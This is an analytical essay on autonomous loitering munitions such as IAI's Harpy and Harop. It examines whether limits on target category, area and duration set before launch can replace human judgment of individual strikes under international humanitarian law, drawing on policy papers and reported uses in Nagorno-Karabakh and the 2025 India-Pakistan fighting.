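# Limits on area and duration as a replacement for human judgment in autonomous attacks

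## Weapons that are launched before their target is known

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) finds that the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states use much the same definition. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

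A smaller group of these weapons searches for targets. Before launch, a person chooses a category of target, an area and a time limit, and the weapon then picks the object to strike. Militaries, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether those choices keep a human in control of the attack. Some make only the weak claim that limits on category, area and time are needed for human control, alongside other measures. The strong claim is that the limits are enough, so no one needs to judge the individual strike.

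The standard example is the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is a loitering munition, an armed aircraft that circles or searches an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces the Harpy to the 1982 Lebanon war, when Israel used anti-radar missiles and decoy drones with great success against air defences. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel.

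### One Harpy mission

The fullest public description of a Harpy mission is Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a trade-press account of the version in service in the mid-2000s.

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and a distant receiver can pick up the transmission. The Harpy carries a library of hostile emitters, so someone must already have gathered data on the enemy's radars and decided which signals to include. This library is the weapon's target profile, the sensor readings it treats as a sign that an object belongs to the target category. The target category is the class of objects that a person authorises the weapon to attack, in this case active air-defence radars. A matching signal is evidence that such a radar is transmitting, but it does not show who is near the radar.

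The crew also enters waypoints in the battery's ground control station to mark out the patrol area. The boundary of this area is the area limit, and the weapon may search and strike only within it. The crew does not need to know where in the area a radar is, and IAI advertises that forces can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. The time limit is the period after launch during which the weapon may strike, which can last no longer than the fuel does.

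Shortly before launch, the crew tests the seeker against a radar simulator. A rocket booster then launches the weapon from a canister on a truck or ship's deck, and the weapon flies itself to the patrol area. There the seeker searches for radar signals along the flight path and to either side. When it detects one, the onboard software compares the signal with the library and ranks it against any other threats. If the signal matches, the weapon dives almost vertically, homing on the signal. The warhead detonates just above the radar so the blast damages the antenna and whatever surrounds it.

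If the radar's crew switches it off before impact, the Harpy can break off the dive and resume circling. If no listed radar transmits during the flight, the weapon destroys itself over a place its operators chose beforehand.

How long the Harpy can fly depends on the version, and the published figures for the older ones conflict. For the Harpy NG ("next generation"), which IAI unveiled in 2016, Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reported about 9 hours in the air at an average of 120 km/h. It said this was 40 percent longer than the previous model, which would give the older weapon roughly six and a half hours. But Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which draws on the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, gives the Harpy a search time of only 2.5 hours and a travel distance of more than 300 miles (about 480 km). Watts and Bode,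 citing the manufacturer, list 9 hours and a range of 200 km under the plain name "Harpy". The 9 hours probably refers to the newer version. The 200 km is probably how far from its launcher the weapon can operate. It cannot be the total distance flown, since 9 hours at 120 km/h comes to more than 1,000 km.

Taking the Harpy NG's speed and endurance, and a patrol area 200 km from the launcher, a mission would run roughly like this:

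| Time | Event | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew loads the signal library, the waypoints and a place for self-destruction | People make every choice |
| 0:00 | The crew launches the weapon | The last human decision |
| 0:00 to about 1:40 | Flight to the patrol area | None |
| About 1:40 to 9:00 | Search; a matching signal can start a dive at any moment | None |
| During a dive | If the radar goes silent, the weapon can return to its search | None; a programmed rule applies |
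| About 9:00 | If nothing has matched, the weapon destroys itself | None; the crew fixed the place before launch |

At 0:00 the operator knows which signals will trigger an attack, where the weapon will search and when its fuel will run out. The operator also has some reason to think that enemy radars are in the area, but does not know which radar the weapon will hit, or whether it will hit one at all. The operator also cannot know where in the area the strike will fall, when it will happen within a window of about seven hours, or who and what will be near the radar by then.

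This timeline applies to the fire-and-forget Harpy. Watts and Bode report that IAI also developed a data link for designating targets remotely. On a weapon with a working link, the last human decision could come later.

### The legal duties

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, apply to any such attack. One is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Military objectives ordinarily include an enemy's air-defence radar but not an airport's civilian radar.

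The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Because the rule allows some civilian harm, somebody must estimate both before the attack.

Precautions are the duties to verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. They apply during an attack as well as when staff plan it.

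The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains all three rules. Israel, India and the United States are not parties to it, but the rules also bind states as customary law. Lundgren and Wood note that Article 51 also prohibits any means of combat that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit.

Someone who applies these rules to a single strike exercises contextual judgment, which means assessing whether that strike is lawful and justified given everything around the target at the time.

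### A missile aimed at a chosen object

Many ordinary guided missiles also cannot be recalled or redirected after launch, so this alone does not distinguish the Harpy. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* describes a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot decides to attack a specific aircraft or group of aircraft based on computer data showing its radar track, altitude, speed, and whether and how its identification system replies. Some missiles lock on only after launch. They fly to a set point, switch on a seeker and attack whatever fits their parameters. The pilot controls the outcome by timing and positioning the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

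The person launching a Harpy, by contrast, sends it to a general area and does not direct it at "any specific radars or even groups of radars". Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomy between 2008 and 2013, adds that the hardware may hardly differ, since an anti-radar missile and a Harpy can have seekers that work in the same way. The Harpy has a longer flight and, most likely, a wider field of view, which suit it to searching. The American HARM, a missile that also homes in on radars, flies for about 4.5 minutes and travels about 55 miles, according to the Brookings article. Even on the lowest estimate of its endurance, the Harpy can stay in the air more than thirty times as long.

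US policy draws the line in the same place. The Pentagon's directive, which Watts quotes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if, once activated, it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups". The same weapon can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how it is meant to be used. Scharre's example is the sensor fuzed weapon, an American air-dropped munition that scatters small heat-seeking charges over a column of tanks. A pilot who has seen the column has chosen the target group, even though nobody has chosen which charge will hit which tank. If the pilot instead drops the munition blind over an area where tanks might be, it selects its own targets.

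Other weapons besides the Harpy can be launched before their target is known. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can be given an area and a target type instead of a specific target. It looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses its radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to assess whether civilians or friendly forces are at risk in the area. Taiwan has built the Chien Hsiang and plans for 104 of them. Watts and Bode report that observers call it a near-copy of the Harpy. The United States, Britain and Germany each began developing fully autonomous loitering munitions but cancelled the work, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of the controversy about autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

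### The Harop and its operator

The Harop, IAI's next design after the Harpy, has a human operator choose the target again. It carries a day-and-night camera and a two-way data link. It flies to a holding area by itself, and an operator then steers it towards the target area, picks a target on the video image and orders the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the operator can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact, and can then send the weapon back to circling or order it to self-destruct. This is a form of recall, which means stopping or redirecting a weapon after launch, either by an operator's command or by the weapon's own rules. The fire-and-forget Harpy can be recalled only by its own rules, which apply when a radar goes silent.

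IAI's current brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous and independent", while its *HAROP* (2025) describes remote supervision by a human in the loop, an endurance of 9 hours and an option to abort. (A human is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for a person's approval before it attacks.) An earlier specification in FlightGlobal listed the Harop with an endurance of 6 hours and a 23 kg warhead.

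In practice, a weapon's name is a poor guide to whether a person approved a given strike, because some models can operate either with a human in the loop or fully autonomously. Boulanin and Verbruggen credit both the Harop and the Harpy NG with these two modes, but add that the autonomous mode seems to be reserved for hunting radars. IAI advertises both modes for the small Mini Harpy. It has a 7 kg warhead and a range of 100 km, and its endurance is 1 hour according to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) or at least 80 minutes according to IAI's website.

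### Reported use in combat

IAI says the Harpy has been successful in combat but does not name a war. The better-documented cases involve the Harop. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh against six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus carrying volunteers. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said seven people on the bus were killed. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept a human in the loop for these strikes. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in the 2020 war to destroy Armenian air defences.

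The largest reported use came in May 2025, when India attacked targets in Pakistan in Operation Sindoor and four days of fighting followed. According to The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025), India sent Harops, Harpys and several other types into Pakistani airspace in three waves between 7 and 10 May. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops. According to Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025), its spokesman also acknowledged that one Harop had damaged a military facility near Lahore and injured four soldiers, and that another had killed one civilian and injured a second at Miano. India said it had neutralised an air-defence site in Lahore. Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* cited a report at the time by the Indian news agency ANI that Harpys had targeted Pakistani air defences, but SSPC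 (2025) pointed out that Indian officials had not confirmed which systems their forces used.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* describes the number of air-defence systems neutralised, based on public data, as "almost negligible" relative to the number of drones launched. Destroying radars may not have been the only aim. Quwa, a defence news site, reported an unconfirmed claim from a purported Pakistani military source that some of the Harops carried equipment to record radar emissions and send them back to India.

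In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian Harop ran critically low on fuel after failing to find radars and accidentally struck the Kirana Hills near Sargodha. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) describes the hills as a nuclear site.

It is still uncertain how much these weapons did by themselves in May 2025. If India fired Harpys in their fire-and-forget form, no person chose the particular radars they attacked. The Harops could have been used in either mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the autonomous mode was reserved for hunting radars, but that does not prove that Indian crews switched it on. Watts and Bode likewise caution that any weapon in their catalogue may have autonomous features that its users' rules of engagement never let them use.

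## The argument that limits set at launch keep humans in control

The crew of a fire-and-forget Harpy makes its last decision at launch, up to nine hours before any strike. People who think the crew still controls the attack reply that by then it has decided everything a human needs to decide. The parts of this argument come from several policy papers. Put together, it runs:

1. Controlling an attack means bringing about the effects one intends and foreseeing the rest. It does not mean being present at each strike.
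2. A person chooses the target category.
3. The area limit and the time limit fix where and when the weapon can use force.
4. Within tight limits, a person can know enough to judge the attack before launch.

Therefore a human has already made the necessary judgment when the weapon leaves its launcher.

Premise 1 is about what "control" means, so weapons tests cannot settle it. People do enter the settings described in premises 2 and 3, and the dispute is over how much those settings achieve. Premise 4 is a factual claim whose truth may vary from launch to launch, and it is much easier to accept for open sea than for a city.

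The strong claim depends on all four premises, while the weak claim requires only that nobody could foresee what the weapon would do without limits. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can also demand an operator who watches the weapon and can call it off. A fire-and-forget Harpy would not meet that demand, however tightly its crew set the limits. The two claims are easy to confuse because "humans must restrict the target type, the area and the duration" can express either one.

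Serious defenders of the strong claim assume that the crew understands the weapon and has good intelligence, so the argument needs premise 4. Taken literally, the claim has no such requirement, and even a crew that typed in three settings and knew nothing about the area would satisfy it.

### Control without being present

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre give the fullest defence of premise 1 in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The British campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" two years earlier, but it had no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre tried to derive one from the weapons that armed forces already use.

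They begin with a case in which control is plainly missing. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is present for every shot and takes a deliberate action each time, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, but has enough sensor data to judge whether the shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control depends on information, and they give it three components:

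- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that they can control its use effectively.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to watch the strike or be able to stop it. Horowitz and Scharre were arguing here against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which had proposed stricter minimum standards in 2014. ICRAC wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", to be able to react to changes since the attack was planned, and to have a quick way to call it off. Horowitz and Scharre object that these standards would outlaw the sling and the catapult. Commanders have always used weapons without a live view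 of the target, and only some recent guided weapons can change course on command.

The same argument applies to artillery shells and cruise missiles in modern war. A gun crew cannot call back a shell, even if someone walks into the target area while it is in the air. A cruise missile can fly for up to several hours (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015), and many guided weapons accept no new orders after launch. The people who fire such a missile may have no up-to-date picture of the target just before impact. They rely on the type of target and a general sense of how likely civilian casualties are at that location. Few people would say that they have lost control of the missile. The Harpy also flies for hours, so the delay between decision and strike cannot by itself remove control.

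A defender of the strong claim can also argue that the Harpy's software makes a check that a shell cannot. A shell lands on its coordinates even if the enemy gun is no longer there. The Harpy dives only if a listed radar is transmitting, and it can break off if the radar goes silent. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, quotes Jovana Davidovic's view that any moral difference depends on "what works better" in practice, and that the operator's distance from the final decision does not matter in itself. On this view, a weapon with no operator is unobjectionable if it hits fewer civilians than one with an operator.

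### When the weapon picks the object

The cruise missile flies a long way, but to a target that a person chose. Scharre and Horowitz suggest calling such weapons "human-targeted" and weapons like the Harpy "self-targeted". An ordinary homing missile would probably run out of fuel without finding anything if its user hadn't picked a target first. The user of a weapon that can search for hours doesn't have to pick one.

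The difference shows in what the user knows at the last human decision:

| Weapon | Which object? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell aimed at a known gun | That gun | The gun's position | Within a minute or two |
| Cruise missile aimed at a building | That building | The building's position | At a planned time, perhaps hours later |
| Landmine laid by hand | Unknown | The exact spot | Unknown |
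| Fire-and-forget Harpy | Unknown, within the target category | Unknown, within the area limit | Unknown, within the time limit |

The landmine, whose user at least knows the spot, is the nearest of the other three. With the Harpy all three answers are ranges.

This changes the judgment the crew has to make. Someone planning a cruise missile strike on a radar can study one place, ask who lives around it, and refuse if too many people do. The Harpy's crew has to judge every place where a listed radar might transmit during the search. Suppose there are ten such sites, all equally likely. Nine are in empty country, and a strike on the tenth would kill about twenty civilians in the flats next door. The expected toll of the launch is two deaths. A commander might accept two expected deaths to destroy an air-defence radar and still refuse to order a strike that would kill twenty people. If each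 strike needed approval, that commander would approve a strike at any of the nine empty sites and refuse one at the tenth. The Harpy would attack at the tenth site too, because the radar there sends out the same signal as it would at the other nine.

The defender has a good answer if the crew knows about the flats, because the crew can then redraw the area limit to leave out the tenth site. A cruise missile planner would also have approved the remaining nine. With an area that holds one known radar and a window of a few minutes, the Harpy becomes a slow missile aimed at a chosen object. So the comparison with shells and cruise missiles holds when the limits are very tight and weakens as they widen. But tight limits remove some of the reason for using the weapon. A crew that launches without knowing where the radars are cannot know which sites to exclude. The weapon would still be useful for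 waiting above known sites until a silent radar switches on, and premise 4 is probably most plausible in that case.

Borsari comes close to the strong claim, arguing that the Harpy's behaviour stays predictable because a person has set the area and the range of radio frequencies in advance, though he accepts that it could cause collateral damage. He is right about the behaviour, since a known signal in a known area will produce a dive, but the effects of the dive are harder to predict. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that the effects of even a system built on fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y" are hard to foresee, because they depend on what surrounds the target at the time. Premise 1 requires foresight of effects, so predictable software is not enough to satisfy it.

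### The Dutch "wider loop"

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) has come closest to adopting the strong claim. It is joint advice to the Dutch government from two official bodies, the AIV (a council on international affairs) and the CAVV (a committee of international lawyers).

The councils started from the usual distinction between humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. A human on the loop can watch the weapon and intervene, but the weapon does not wait for approval. A human out of the loop cannot intervene, and the councils gave the Harpy as an example. They then argued that there are two loops. The narrow loop is the weapon's own process of selecting and attacking a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose weapons, plan the mission and consider what may happen to civilians. Someone out of the narrow loop can still have a decisive role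 in the wider one, and the councils looked for meaningful human control there.

The councils' reasoning follows the four premises closely. People decide on the target type, the time frame and the area, which strongly affect whether an attack is lawful. The weapon "does not make any decisions", because it only follows human rules in response to its sensors. A commander must be able to foresee what might happen but need not predict exactly what will. To do this, the commander needs to know how often the sensors misread a signal and whether civilians are in the area. The decision to use force is made earlier, so responsibility shifts from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who deploys the weapon and the soldier who activates it. The councils therefore saw no gap in accountability.

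This is very close to the strong claim, because the councils defined an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch, yet thought it could be under meaningful human control. They attached serious conditions, endorsing Horowitz and Scharre's three components and calling for more restraint the longer the gap between activation and attack. They expected few responsible uses. They thought use would generally be acceptable on the high seas, in the air and on thinly populated land, but that for at least a decade a commander probably could not be sure of meeting the legal requirements in many other places. These conditions reduce the number of launches for which premise 4 is true, but they do not restore a person's judgment of the strike.

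The Dutch government took up the idea and told parliament that people remain in the wider loop because they program the targets' features and decide whether to use the weapon. The GroenLinks party replied that the government was wrong to accept control in the wider loop and should insist on control "on the loop" at the very least. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, called the Dutch approach "overly permissive" because it places control in the planning stage.

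The critics have a point that requiring people in the wider loop rules out very little, since every weapon that people plan to use and then launch meets that requirement. Only a weapon that set its own military objectives and chose its own time and place of deployment would fail, and the councils themselves could not see why a state would want one. A careful Harpy launch and a reckless one would both pass, so the conditions about information are needed to distinguish them.

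In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), AIV and CAVV moved towards the weak claim. They dropped the "loop" vocabulary as unhelpful and called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they had not done in 2015. For weapons they called semi-autonomous, they proposed criteria for regulation. Far-reaching autonomy would be acceptable only if the deployment was short, the area limited and the targets clearly defined. They wanted less autonomy where many civilians are present, and would allow more where a state takes steps to keep civilians out. They also thought operators should be able to monitor the weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it might kill. On this view, the three limits are necessary but are only some of the criteria.

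This leaves the Harpy's status unclear. AIV and CAVV now listed it as semi-autonomous, a category borrowed from the French defence ministry's ethics committee. They also adopted a five-level scale of autonomy. At the top level, a weapon selects and attacks targets based on goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement. The councils wrote that weapons at this level are under no human control and are incompatible with international humanitarian law. A fire-and-forget Harpy seems to fit this level exactly. If it does, the councils rejected in 2021 the kind of control they had accepted in 2015.

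### Three types of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* makes the clearest case for the weak claim. It came out of a project that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran jointly with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three types and argue that human control needs a combination of them.

**Control over the weapon's parameters** includes the limits on target category, area and time, limits on the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that switch it off.

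**Control over the environment.** The user operates the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeps civilians out while it is active. Armies have put fences and warning signs around minefields, and air-defence crews warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay away. These measures have had mixed results. Fences and signs did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, which a treaty banned in 1997.

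**Control through supervision.** An operator watches the weapon while it works and can intervene or switch it off.

The first two types overlap, since a commander can draw the area limit around empty land. But the area limit restricts only the weapon, so a family could still drive into the area an hour after launch. A fence or a radio warning might stop them.

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that control over parameters alone could ensure lawful attacks in most modern combat. They write that such limits can support contextual judgment but cannot replace it, and they think human supervision is needed in "all but the most static and predictable" settings. In their view, the user may reasonably rely on the assumptions made at launch if the weapon attacks only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and nothing about the targets is likely to change while it operates.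 So they accept something like the strong claim for a few situations but not as a general rule. Targets that are military by nature can still be near civilians, as when an air-defence radar is parked in a town.

The experts at the project's 2019 workshop in Stockholm fell into two broad groups. One expected better technology to reduce the control that users need during an attack, while the other held that the law requires human judgment however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted all three types of control as a practical minimum. They therefore both support some form of the weak claim and disagree mostly about the strong one.

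Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejects the wider loop more directly. In *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, she argues that what people do in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control by the user at the point of use, including during a specific attack. Limits that a crew enters just before launch count as control at the point of use, but they count as control during the attack only if someone can still change them.

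Supervision also has problems, which Boulanin and colleagues describe. People are bad at watching machines that usually work. They come to trust the machine too much, or too little after a run of false alarms, and they may not understand an emergency in time. After the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who sees only that a signal matches and has seconds to object is not much better off than the person with the light bulb. These problems support the strong claim a little, because a careful decision before launch may be better than a hurried veto, but they do not show that the decision before launch is enough.

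### Which premise each objection attacks

The objection that machines should not make life-and-death decisions challenges premise 1. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish an ethics of results, which concerns how many people a weapon harms, from an ethics of process, which concerns how the decision to use force was made. Premise 1 reflects an ethics of results. Under an ethics of process, a person has to reason about each use of force and answer for it. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack only uninhabited military objects such as rockets. Better intelligence would not answer the objection, which would stand even if the crew had foreseen every effect. ICRAC's demand for a way to call off the attack also conflicts with premise 1, but for a more practical reason, since ICRAC wants commanders to be able to react when the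 situation changes.

Other critics accept that control is about foreseeing effects but doubt that choosing a target category does much to secure it. This is a problem for premise 2, because a person chooses the category but the weapon responds to a target profile, which may cover different objects. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape. In a populated area it might attack a school bus, although nobody put school buses in the target category.

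"Fix" could be too strong a word in premise 3, because the limits bound the area and period of the strike but don't determine where or when it will fall within them. Article 36 lists four things that raise the risk to civilians: a longer operation, a wider area, broader target parameters, and more people and objects in the area that might match them. A crew sets the first three, but the fourth depends on who and what is there. The weapon also has to stay within the limits. In 2021, AIV and CAVV recommended that designers make a weapon switch itself off if it operates for longer, or over a larger area, than planned.

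Most of the practical objections concern premise 4. What the crew knew at launch may no longer be true when the weapon strikes. Boulanin and colleagues note, for example, that civilians may move close to a target, or that enemy troops may leave a house, which then stops being a military objective. More can change in a larger area or during a longer search, so these objections are strongest against the loosest limits.

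Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because "the attack" in premise 4 could mean the whole mission or a single strike. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several objects, but thinks control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need consideration at the time. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether every attack needs its own human control. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, since anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger from that moment. Others hold that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The earlier starting point supports the strong claim, because it makes the launch decision a decision about the attack. But it also means that the duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies throughout the flight, when the crew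 of a fire-and-forget weapon cannot cancel it.

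## Choosing a category of target instead of a particular target

Of the three limits, the target category is closest to the terms of the law, because distinction is also a rule about kinds of object. A commander who authorises attacks on active air-defence radars has chosen a class of objects that are almost always military objectives, which gives premise 2 much of its appeal. But the commander has not chosen the particular radar that the weapon hits or its exact location.

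*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, examines what it means to choose a category of target instead of a particular one. A gun crew sends a shell to a chosen place at a chosen time, so the shell needs no description of its target. Landmines, missile defences and the Harpy instead strike when their sensors register something that fits a stored description, so somebody has to write one that a sensor can use.

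### Category, profile and object

No sensor can detect enemy ownership or a role in air defence, so the Harpy relies on a library of signals as a proxy for both. In flight, it dives on any transmitter that emits one of those signals. The weapon thus uses a profile, which is a set of readings, to apply an abstract category to a particular machine with particular people near it.

Each of these can fail to fit the one before. Most of the examples below come from Article 36:

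| Weapon | Category the user has in mind | Target profile | What else can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Enemy soldiers | Weight above about 10 kg | Civilians, animals, vehicles |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Enemy vehicles | Weight above about 150 kg | Civilian vehicles |
| Heat-seeking anti-tank munition | Armoured vehicles | Heat and shape of a vehicle | Buses, cars, lorries |
| Weapon set to the sound of individual enemy ships | Those ships | Their acoustic signatures | Little or nothing |
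| Harpy | Active enemy air-defence radars | Signals in the library | A captured radar, or a civilian one with a similar signal |

A category can be wrong before anyone builds a profile for it. In "signature strikes", drone operators attack groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity, without knowing who the men are. Although people take part before and during each strike, Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) reports the criticism that the categories do not match the legal ones well enough. A category of "enemy soldiers" has a similar defect, since it would ordinarily include wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law forbids attacking.

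More often the category is sound but the profile also matches things outside it. The BLU-108, the submunition inside the American sensor fuzed weapon, has warheads that use an infrared sensor to find hot objects and a laser to measure their outline. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2009) wrote in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that these warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries in a civilian area. Weight doesn't reliably separate vehicles from people either. Article 36 cites tests at Loughborough University in which a skipping child could press down hard enough to set off a common anti-vehicle mine.

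Radar signals are more distinctive than heat or weight, but a civilian radar can still resemble a military one. Suppose an airport's radar transmits at a frequency and pulse rate close to those of a listed military radar. A loose entry in the weapon's target library would cover both. Tightening the entry would exclude the airport's radar, but the weapon might then miss the military radar after its crew changed the settings. Moyes describes this as a general trade-off, in which narrow profiles miss real targets and crude ones need tighter control over where people use the weapon.

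The profile can also lead the weapon to the wrong object even when it works perfectly. If troops overrun an enemy radar station and leave the radar running, it transmits exactly the signal in the library, and the Harpy dives on equipment that its own side now holds. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and Lucy Suchman point out that the Harpy's ability to tell friend from foe depends on the accuracy of its database. A database that described every model of radar correctly could still be wrong about who was operating the captured one.

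A weapon that starts out following a target chosen by a person can also go wrong in this way. In 2008 the US Air Force invited proposals for submunitions able to "reacquire" a target they had lost. Sharkey worried that if a targeted truck overtook a school bus, the weapon might lock onto the bus instead.

Moyes concludes that a commander needs to know everything that will trigger the weapon, including things nobody wants to hit. Engineers who tested a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles could not honestly tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. Machine learning makes this harder, because objects that wrongly match a learned profile may look nothing like the target to a person. Better tests, sensors and databases would reduce all these errors, but they would not help when the weapon detects a real enemy radar somewhere it should not be attacked.

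### A real radar beside a hospital

Suppose the library is correct and the signal comes from a working enemy air-defence radar, but the radar is in the car park of a hospital full of patients.

The radar is a military objective, so an attack aimed at it can satisfy the rule of distinction. Proportionality is harder to assess, because somebody has to estimate both how many patients and staff the blast would kill or injure and what destroying this radar would achieve. The advantage could be large if the radar is guiding missiles towards aircraft that are about to arrive, but close to nothing if it covers a valley that nobody plans to fly over. The strike might be lawful in the first case and would almost certainly be unlawful in the second.

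The duty to take precautions also requires an attacker who can choose between several objectives of similar military value to pick the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. The Harpy's software ranks the radars it detects by the threat they pose, and that ranking gives no reason to prefer a radar on an empty hillside to an equally valuable one beside the hospital.

If the radar is on the hospital's roof, the attacker must also consider the building's protection. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the protection ends only if the other side ignores it. A crew that does not know which radar its weapon will hit cannot warn that hospital. The patients would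 still count in the proportionality assessment even if the building lost its protection.

All these judgments depend on facts about the surroundings. As with the ten radar sites earlier, the signal is the same at each place, so even a perfect library could not distinguish a radar at the hospital from one on the hillside. Watts and Bode list a radio-frequency seeker as the Harpy's only sensor, so the weapon cannot detect a hospital.

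The same gap exists even when a category contains no civilian objects. Missile defences, for example, shoot at incoming rockets and shells, but Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) notes that in a populated area even a successful interception can produce shrapnel that injures or kills civilians.

### Who raised the objection

Sharkey may have been the first to apply this objection to the Harpy. His 2009 article on the BLU-108 did not mention it, but in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) he wrote that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on top of a school. A year later, he and Suchman added the example of a hospital. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* makes the related point that users of such weapons assume the signal comes from an anti-aircraft installation, but detecting the signal does not establish that the target is legitimate.

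Sharkey presented the case of a radar on a school roof as a failure of distinction, which is right if the radar is civilian. If it is a real air-defence radar, a defender of the weapon can reply that it has found a military objective, as its crew intended. The objection is stronger if it is about proportionality and precautions, because it then holds even when the weapon has identified the radar correctly.

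Sharkey distinguished two proportionality problems. The "easy" problem is choosing a munition that does less damage, and the US military already had software to help with it. He imagined a strike near a school with 200 children in which such software reduced the deaths to 50. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to strike at all, given what the attack would achieve and whom it would kill. Authorising a category of target solves neither problem, since a commander can judge that radars are generally worth attacking and still refuse to attack a particular one.

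### Checking the sites beforehand

Defenders of these weapons can answer that the weapon does not need to recognise a hospital if its crew has already checked for one. Hospitals do not move, and armed forces can map them along with schools and housing. Before launch, staff can compare those maps with the known or likely locations of enemy radars and exclude those where an attack would endanger civilians. A person has then considered the surroundings, and the seeker only has to find the radar.

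Sharkey conceded part of this in 2009. He thought the law could treat the use of autonomous weapons like a bombing mission if commanders could confine them to a "kill box", a US military term for a defined area open to attack. He also held that only accurate human targeting judgments kept the BLU-108 within the law, which implies that a person's judgment before release can make up for what a sensor lacks. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, likewise accepts that narrowly restricted domains may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

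The reply, like redrawing the area limit in the ten-site example, works only if the crew knows where the radars might be. Mobile radars are a particular problem because the crew may know where the hospital is without knowing where a radar will move next.

Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), written for the Geneva Academy, calls for people to limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust. People can set those limits before launch, but the crew of a fire-and-forget weapon cannot adjust the attack afterwards.

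Accepting the reply also weakens the strong claim. When a check keeps the weapon away from the hospital, the protection comes from the area limit and the crew's knowledge of the place, not from the target category, which the check leaves unchanged.

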